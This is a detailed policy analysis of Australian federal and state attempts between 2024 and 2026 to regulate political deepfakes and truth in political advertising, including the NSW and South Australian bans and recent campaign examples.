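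Pittwater Online News' *Federal Electoral Reform Bill passed by The Labor-Liberal Alliance* (2025) reports that Farrell gave a different reason for not proceeding with truth in advertising, which was that it lacked support. The donations bill, introduced on the same day, passed both houses on 13 February 2025 after Labor made concessions to the Liberals. Parliament could therefore pass a complicated electoral law in under three months if the two largest parties agreed.

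The claim that the communications bill lacked the numbers is debatable. Labor, the Greens, Pocock, Lambie and Thorpe held 39 of the Senate's 76 seats, a bare majority. Pocock, Lambie and Thorpe had also sponsored a truth in advertising bill with the Greens' Larissa Waters in March. But all of them would have had to accept the government's version, and the crossbench was angry about the donations bill. Labor also had a reason to want Coalition support, since a future Coalition government could repeal a law it had opposed. Farrell's explanation is plausible if he meant support from both major parties, but Labor never put the bill to a vote to test whether it could pass without the Coalition.

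Collins, writing on a University of New South Wales human rights blog, attributes the federal parliament's hesitance over truth laws to fear of a chilling effect on political communication. The chair of parliament's human rights committee, Burns (2025), in *Human Rights Joint Committee Report*, told the House on 5 February that the committee had recommended an amendment to help make the bill compatible with human rights. The government could have negotiated over such an amendment, so the recommendation does not explain why the bill never went beyond the day of its introduction. The bill lapsed on 28 March 2025, when parliament was dissolved for the election.

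That month the government also answered the Electoral Matters Committee's report on the 2022 election in its *Government response to the JSCEM final report* (2025). AAP's *Political truth laws get tick, AI threat to poll pruned* reported that the government agreed truth in political advertising would strengthen electoral integrity, although it had shelved its own bill while it concentrated on donations and spending. The endorsement came too late to affect the coming campaign. Pocock accused Labor of lacking the courage to stand behind its convictions.

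### AI in the ACT and federal elections

The ACT election of October 2024 was the first under the territory's truth in political advertising law. The Canberra Liberals published a deepfake of Andrew Barr, the Labor chief minister. Ng (2025) interviewed politicians and party officials after the vote and reported in *Submission to the Inquiry into the operation of the 2024 ACT Election* that very few complaints had been made. The Liberals said they had received none, which suggests that nobody used the law to challenge the Barr video.

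The electoral commissioner upheld one complaint, about a Labor advertisement that misquoted Leanne Castley, the Liberals' deputy leader, as saying "women should definitely not be allowed abortions". Castley had opposed only making abortions easy to get on request. A ban on inaccurate and misleading statements covered the advertisement however it was made, whereas a ban on AI would have applied only if Labor had used AI to make it.

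The case also shows how slowly such a law can work. News that the commissioner had ordered the advertisement's removal came on 18 October, the day before polling day. In another case, Independents for Canberra complained three and a half weeks before the election and received a decision one or two days before it. Nick Tyrrell, the president of the Canberra Liberals, told Ng that an offending advertisement had run on prime-time television during the AFL grand final, while the retraction appeared only on social media. The federal bill's two-day limit would have addressed the delay, but would not necessarily have ensured that a retraction reached the same audience as the advertisement.

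All the people Ng interviewed in the ACT supported the law, and none thought it had chilled speech. They were a small group of political insiders in a territory with a fairly civil political culture, so their experience may not carry over to a national campaign. Ng recommended extending the law to generative AI and banning deceptive deepfakes. The ANU Law Reform and Social Justice Research Hubs made a similar proposal to the same inquiry, including prominent disclosure when campaigners use generative AI to create or significantly alter electoral matter. *‘Truth in Political Advertising’ Laws* (Ng 2024), a wider study based on 34 interviews, recommended limiting truth laws to statements of fact and considering AI regulation as a further reform.

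Australia held its federal election on 3 May 2025 without new rules on deepfakes or false advertising. Browne (2025) of the Australia Institute, a think tank that supports truth laws, wrote afterwards that it was still "perfectly legal to lie in a political ad". There is little evidence that deepfakes were important in the campaign. Pocock later said something similar. Although this was only his impression, it carries some weight because a damaging example would have helped the case for a ban.

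The gaps in the law also made deepfakes hard to count. South Korea's regulator had a legal duty to look for them. In Australia, the AEC had no role in policing fake policy announcements and campaigners did not have to label AI material, so an official count would have depended heavily on what platforms, journalists and rival parties noticed.

The May result is consistent with the AEC's view that there is no evidence that AI has decided an election result. Labor won 94 of the 150 seats in the House of Representatives, so deceiving a few thousand voters could not plausibly have changed who governed. But the independent Nicolette Boele won the Sydney seat of Bradfield by 26 votes, and in a contest that close, even a fake with a small local audience could affect the result.

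## Federal and state proposals since the 2025 election

On 30 July 2025, less than three months after the election, Pocock, Steggall and Chaney introduced their own Electoral Communications Bill. Little in it appears to have been new. The summary in the Parliament of Australia's *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Electoral Communications) Bill 2025 (No. 2)* (2025) lists the same measures, in almost the same words, as Parliament's summary of the government's lapsed bill. These include the ban on misleading material, the labelling duty and the panel.

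The two versions differed most clearly in their sponsors and timing. The government introduced its version about six months before an election, while the crossbench left parliament almost three years before the next one. Labor would also find it awkward to oppose its own draft.

The bill was a retreat from Pocock's 2024 position, when he wanted to keep all generative AI out of election material. Under the bill, a party could use an AI-drawn picture or a synthetic voice if it labelled the material and did not mislead anyone. Browne presented it simply as a truth in political advertising law. The bill was still before the Senate in November 2025, when Pocock tried a different approach.

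### The My Face, My Rights Bill

Pocock introduced the Online Safety and Other Legislation Amendment (My Face, My Rights) Bill 2025 on 24 November. It is an online safety bill rather than an electoral law, and would protect any Australian, adult or child, whose face or voice someone fakes without consent. Pocock's *New bill to protect identity in deepfake future* (2025) describes the aim as giving people "an explicit right over the use of their face and voice".

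According to Dundas Lawyers' *Bill to allow victims of AI deepfakes to sue for emotional damages*, the bill would define deepfake material as media that realistically depicts a person's face or voice and is false because someone used technology to create or significantly alter it. This would include media made with ordinary editing software as well as AI. An Australian resident who posted such material online, knowing that the person depicted did not consent, would face a civil penalty of up to $165,000, or up to $825,000 for a company.

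To have a deepfake removed, the person depicted would first complain to the platform or to whoever posted it. If it was still online 48 hours later and the person had also complained to the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, the commissioner could issue a removal notice. The recipient would then have 24 hours to take all reasonable steps to remove the deepfake. A platform might act sooner, but this process could take three days even if the commissioner decided instantly, so a candidate depicted in a deepfake posted on the Thursday before a Saturday election could not rely on it.

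The person could also sue anyone who used the material knowing it was fake, or not caring whether it was, if the use caused detriment or earned a profit. Detriment would include distress, damage to reputation and "being misrepresented in relation to a matter". The bill's defences are drawn from defamation law and include honest opinion and publication on a matter of public interest. Kate Chaney's *Victims of AI deepfakes could sue for emotional damages under new bill* (2025), a summary of press coverage, also lists exemptions for journalism, satire, law enforcement and children. The bill's penalties are civil, although the summary describes it as an attempt to "criminalise" sharing deepfakes.

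The bill would give politicians the same protection as anyone else. Pocock said it would apply to political campaigns and pointed to his own 2024 videos, which it would probably have prohibited. They were realistic, he posted them himself, and nothing suggests that Albanese or Dutton had consented. His spoken warning would have done little to exclude them from the definition, which covers false depictions whether or not they deceive anyone. He could have claimed the satire exemption, but the clips were a serious demonstration. If one of the leaders had sued, the public interest defence might have protected him, and the court could have considered his warning when setting damages.

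A drawback of treating political deepfakes as a matter of personal rights is that a prime minister could have a critic's video removed at any time, not just during a campaign, even if the critic openly disclosed that it was fake. The July bill would have been more lenient towards Pocock's demonstration, because viewers who are told a clip is fake are hard to mislead.

The Spectator Australia's *Protecting victims of explicit AI content online* (2025) objected that parliament could amend the eSafety Commissioner's existing powers instead. Much of the bill amends the Act that grants those powers, so the disagreement is partly about how far to go. *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW* (Roth and Gotsis, 2026), a research paper for the New South Wales parliament, explains that the existing powers cover sexually explicit deepfakes of politicians but not other political deepfakes.

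According to Dundas Lawyers, the commissioner could issue a removal notice under the bill only after an Australian resident had broken the rule on posting. If so, the bill would be little use against foreign accounts. Roth and Gotsis cite an ABC report from March 2026 about foreign Facebook accounts that used an AI version of Pauline Hanson, the leader of the right-wing party One Nation, to manipulate Australians.

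Pocock said he might ask the Senate to send the bill to a committee in 2026. The Senate had not debated it by 21 April, and Digital Policy Alert's *Online safety and other legislation amendment (My face, My rights) Bill 2025* (2025) still listed it as under deliberation in June.

### Federal parliament in 2026

The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response to the Senate AI committee on 1 April, almost eighteen months after the committee's interim report recommended a review of possible deepfake bans.

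De Silva reports in *AI disinformation* that Labor, in its review of the 2025 election, accused its opponents of using AI to spread disinformation, including unlabelled videos and images. The reviewers also noticed campaigners moving away from obvious viral clips and towards thousands of slightly different versions of one message, which a panel or commissioner examining one complaint at a time would struggle to handle. The review does not contradict Pocock's impression that deepfakes played little part in the election, because it is a party's account of its rivals, and unlabelled AI material is not necessarily a deepfake or even false.

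Steggall introduced another truth in political advertising bill in June 2026. McKay, in *MP Zali Stegall makes bid against political deepfakes and campaign disinformation*, reports that it carried fines of up to $300,000 and that parts of One Nation's "fire the liar" advertising campaign would probably breach it. *Without these laws our democracy is broken* (2026), published by the Australia Institute's news site The Point, describes a proposed Independent Political Advertising Standards Board. A separate board, like the panel in the earlier bills, could spare the AEC from deciding what is true.

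That month the Electoral Matters Committee also published an interim report, which left generative AI for a final report due in November 2026. By early December the committee did not appear to have published any recommendations on AI.

On 14 October, electoral commissioner Jeff Pope set out the AEC's position to a parliamentary committee examining AI. The Queenslander reports that he raised the possibility of a legal duty to label deepfakes. He said the AEC could act against campaign material without a proper authorisation, educate voters and publish general corrections, but could only very rarely rule on whether something was true. Chaney asked him about deepfakes of the prime minister handing "a bag of cash to someone dodgy" and biting the head off a puppy. Pope said the AEC could not stop either, because neither concerned how to cast a vote.

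Pope also warned that requiring the AEC to make more judgements would increase the risk of challenges to its impartiality, and that a total ban on deepfakes might breach the implied freedom of political communication. His position was close to that of Rogers, who had preferred clear warnings in 2024. A labelling duty would suit an impartial regulator because deciding whether a campaign used AI involves less political judgement than deciding whether its message is true. Detecting AI use may be technically harder, however. According to a 2026 British government report cited by Roth and Gotsis, deepfake detection is still at an early stage and users generally lack confidence in the tools.

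Parliament passed an electoral amendment bill on 25 November 2026. Reports describe only changes to political funding and disclosure, so the bill probably did not change the law on deepfakes. The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published its final report at about the same time. Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* quotes Lynette Owens of the consumer security business TrendLife, who welcomed the committee's view that people need more control over how AI-generated content uses their image, voice and likeness. That principle is closer to Pocock's November 2025 bill than to electoral law, and the government would still have to legislate for it.

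### South Australia, New South Wales and the ACT

Two states legislated before any federal law was in place. South Australia amended its Electoral Act in 2024 to add deepfake rules to its truth in political advertising law. According to the Electoral Commission of South Australia, the rules ban publishing or distributing an AI-generated electoral advertisement that depicts a simulated person doing something the real person did not do, unless that person has given permission. Other AI-generated electoral advertisements must state that they are artificially generated. The maximum fine under either rule is $5,000 for a person and $10,000 for an organisation, and the commissioner can request a withdrawal and a corrective statement.

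The example label in the Electoral Commission of South Australia's *Candidate Briefings Jan 2026* (2026) reads "This is a prescribed artificially generated electoral advertisement", which may puzzle many voters. According to the briefing, complainants must supply proof because the commission will not gather further evidence. A candidate might easily prove that they never said something, but find it much harder to prove that an opponent used AI rather than a skilled impersonator. At the 2022 election, before the deepfake rules existed, the commission received 222 allegations of Electoral Act breaches and substantiated 55.

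The Indian Sun's *Deepfakes and Robocalls outlawed ahead of SA's 2026 election* (2025) reports that the same reforms banned parties, candidates, members of parliament and their agents from making unsolicited automated calls with pre-recorded election messages. That would prohibit robocalls like the fake Dutton ones that Rogers had to consider in 2024, if a party was behind them in a state campaign. It is unclear whether anyone used the deepfake ban at the March 2026 state election, and an absence of deepfakes would not prove that the law had deterred them.

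New South Wales followed when its parliament passed the *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Elections) Bill 2026* on 26 March 2026. The bill received assent on 7 April (NSW Parliament, 2026). Roth and Gotsis explain that its two AI offences took effect on assent and apply from the issue of the writ until 6 pm on election day. The offences would therefore not cover a convincing fake released a month before the writ.

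Section 189A prohibits digitally generated electoral material that depicts a simulated person performing an act the real person did not perform, unless that person consents in writing. An individual who breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $6,600, six months in prison, or both, and an organisation faces a fine of up to $33,000. Section 189B, which carries lower fines, requires labels on material if a reasonable person would think that a digitally created person, event or place in it was real. A video must carry both a written and a spoken statement. The text published by the NSW Parliament excludes cartoons and animated drawings from both offences.

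Neither offence is limited to political parties, so a private citizen who shares a deepfake of a candidate could commit one. A defence covers people who had no part in deciding the content and could not reasonably have known that it broke the law, but it would not protect someone who knowingly shared a fake.

The first offence does not require deception, and labelling the video is no defence. Someone who repeated Pocock's demonstration during a New South Wales election, using that state's leaders and the same spoken warning, would probably break the law. Under federal law, Pocock might have argued that his main purpose was to change the law. That argument would be difficult to make under the New South Wales Act because it defines electoral matter to include anything capable of influencing a vote.

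Most of the parliamentary debate on the offences was about whether they breached the implied freedom of political communication. The opposition argued that they did and proposed a defence of substantial truth or fair comment. The government refused, saying the bill was already targeted enough to protect satire and robust debate. The exclusion for cartoons partly supports this, but satirists who use realistic video have no similar protection. In 2021, the legal scholar Andrew Ray had proposed a narrower offence covering altered images containing inaccurate or misleading statements on electoral matters, with defences including comedy and satire, and education.

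The two Australian states are unusual in combining a ban with a labelling rule. Roth and Gotsis report that 24 of the 26 American states with political deepfake laws require disclosure, and only Minnesota and Texas prohibit deepfakes for a period before an election. The social media company X Corp challenged the Minnesota ban in April 2025, and the case was still undecided a year later. The Coalition senators had wanted to learn from the American states, which offer many examples of labelling but few of bans.

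The ACT government was not ready to update its laws to tackle AI deepfakes, and the attorney-general, Tara Cheyne, had a "watching brief" on elections elsewhere before the territory's next vote in 2028 (Fenwicke, 2025). Cheyne said AI was developing so quickly that a new law could soon be out of date. The territory's electoral commission had already asked for changes, saying it would have had no recourse if someone had raised concerns about AI at the 2024 election.

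Mark Fletcher, a researcher at the Australian National University, told the ACT inquiry that the law need not mention AI. Campaigners could also deceive voters with Photoshop, look-alikes and voice mimics, and the Canberra Liberals had used a mimic in 2024. The South Australian and New South Wales bans would not apply to a human impersonator, but a truth-in-political-advertising law might. The ACT can wait partly because it already has such a law.

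During an election, New South Wales prohibits a deepfake of a rival leader promising a new tax, but not a printed leaflet that falsely says the leader promised one. In November 2026, a petition with 31,537 signatures forced a parliamentary debate on truth in political advertising. According to The Point's *NSW heads towards election without laws against misleading political ads* (2026), neither Labor nor the Coalition committed to a law. Jacqui Scruby, the independent member who sponsored the petition, called the arguments against one a "bit of a cop-out", since South Australia and the ACT already had such laws.

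Jenny Aitchison, the Labor minister who had introduced the AI offences, mentioned them in her reply. She also cited a 2024 committee report on the practical difficulties of a truth law, but said these difficulties did not mean "that we walk away". She observed that people do not need a camera or a video to distort the truth, which is a good argument for the law the petitioners wanted, because the AI offences do not cover older methods.

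### AI video in Victoria and Tasmania

By late 2026, parties were using varied AI material in their advertising. Bill Browne gives the following examples in The Point's *As nation loses its way on AI-generated deepfakes* (2026), which argues for truth laws. In Victoria, the Liberals ran deepfake advertisements based on rumours that the Labor premier, Ben Carroll, sometimes napped during the working day. Labor published a Halloween-themed advertisement in which the Liberal leader, Jess Wilson, and One Nation's Warren Pickering supposedly threatened to "Americanise" health care. One Nation opened its campaign with an AI-generated video that a Guardian article called a "collection of racist tropes".

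The Halloween advertisement looks like caricature, and few viewers would mistake it for a recording. Its claim about health care is mostly a prediction about what opponents might do, so a truth law would be unlikely to cover it. A ban like the one in New South Wales might cover it, because the advertisement puts real politicians in a scene that never happened. The outcome could depend on whether a court saw the footage as an animated drawing, which has little to do with whether it deceived anyone. Pocock's November 2025 bill would apply only if the faces or voices were realistic, and even then Labor could claim that the advertisement was satire.

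The Carroll advertisements are harder to classify. A viewer might recognise the footage as fake and still believe the rumour. A truth law would require a regulator to decide whether the advertisement made a factual claim about the premier's habits and whether that claim was accurate. Under the New South Wales ban, a realistic AI scene of Carroll asleep would probably be an offence even if he did nap at work, because the scene itself was invented. The New South Wales opposition's proposed defence of substantial truth might have changed that result. A label would identify the footage as artificial without addressing the rumour.

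Tasmania's premier, Jeremy Rockliff, wrongly claimed that a public school was removing all references to Christmas from its end-of-year celebrations. Eric Abetz, a minister in the Liberal government, then posted an AI video of a sad child who had practised the part of a shepherd before the school cancelled the nativity play. The child was apparently invented, so neither a ban on simulating real people nor Pocock's bill would apply. A labelling rule could require Abetz to disclose that the child was not real. Only a truth law could address the false claim about the school, which would have been just as false in a typed post. Rules limited to election periods would not have applied, since Tasmania was not holding a state election at the time.

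After critics complained, Abetz posted an AI video of himself playing basketball. A ban on unauthorised impersonation would not cover the video because he consented to it.

One Nation's video presents a similar problem if its characters were invented. A labelling rule could apply if the characters looked real, but a truth law would apply only to a specific false statement, which a racist stereotype may not contain.

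Evidence from abroad suggests that these borderline cases are common. Roth and Gotsis describe a study of 70 political deepfakes from the 2024 American presidential election, in which 78.3 per cent were not intended to deceive and relied on humour, emotion or cultural references. The rest were potentially deceptive. The sample was small and came from a database that includes only incidents its compilers consider socially or politically significant, so the proportions may differ in Australia. If they are similar, a ban on all deepfakes of politicians would mostly restrict material that was not meant to deceive, most of which a law against deception would not restrict.
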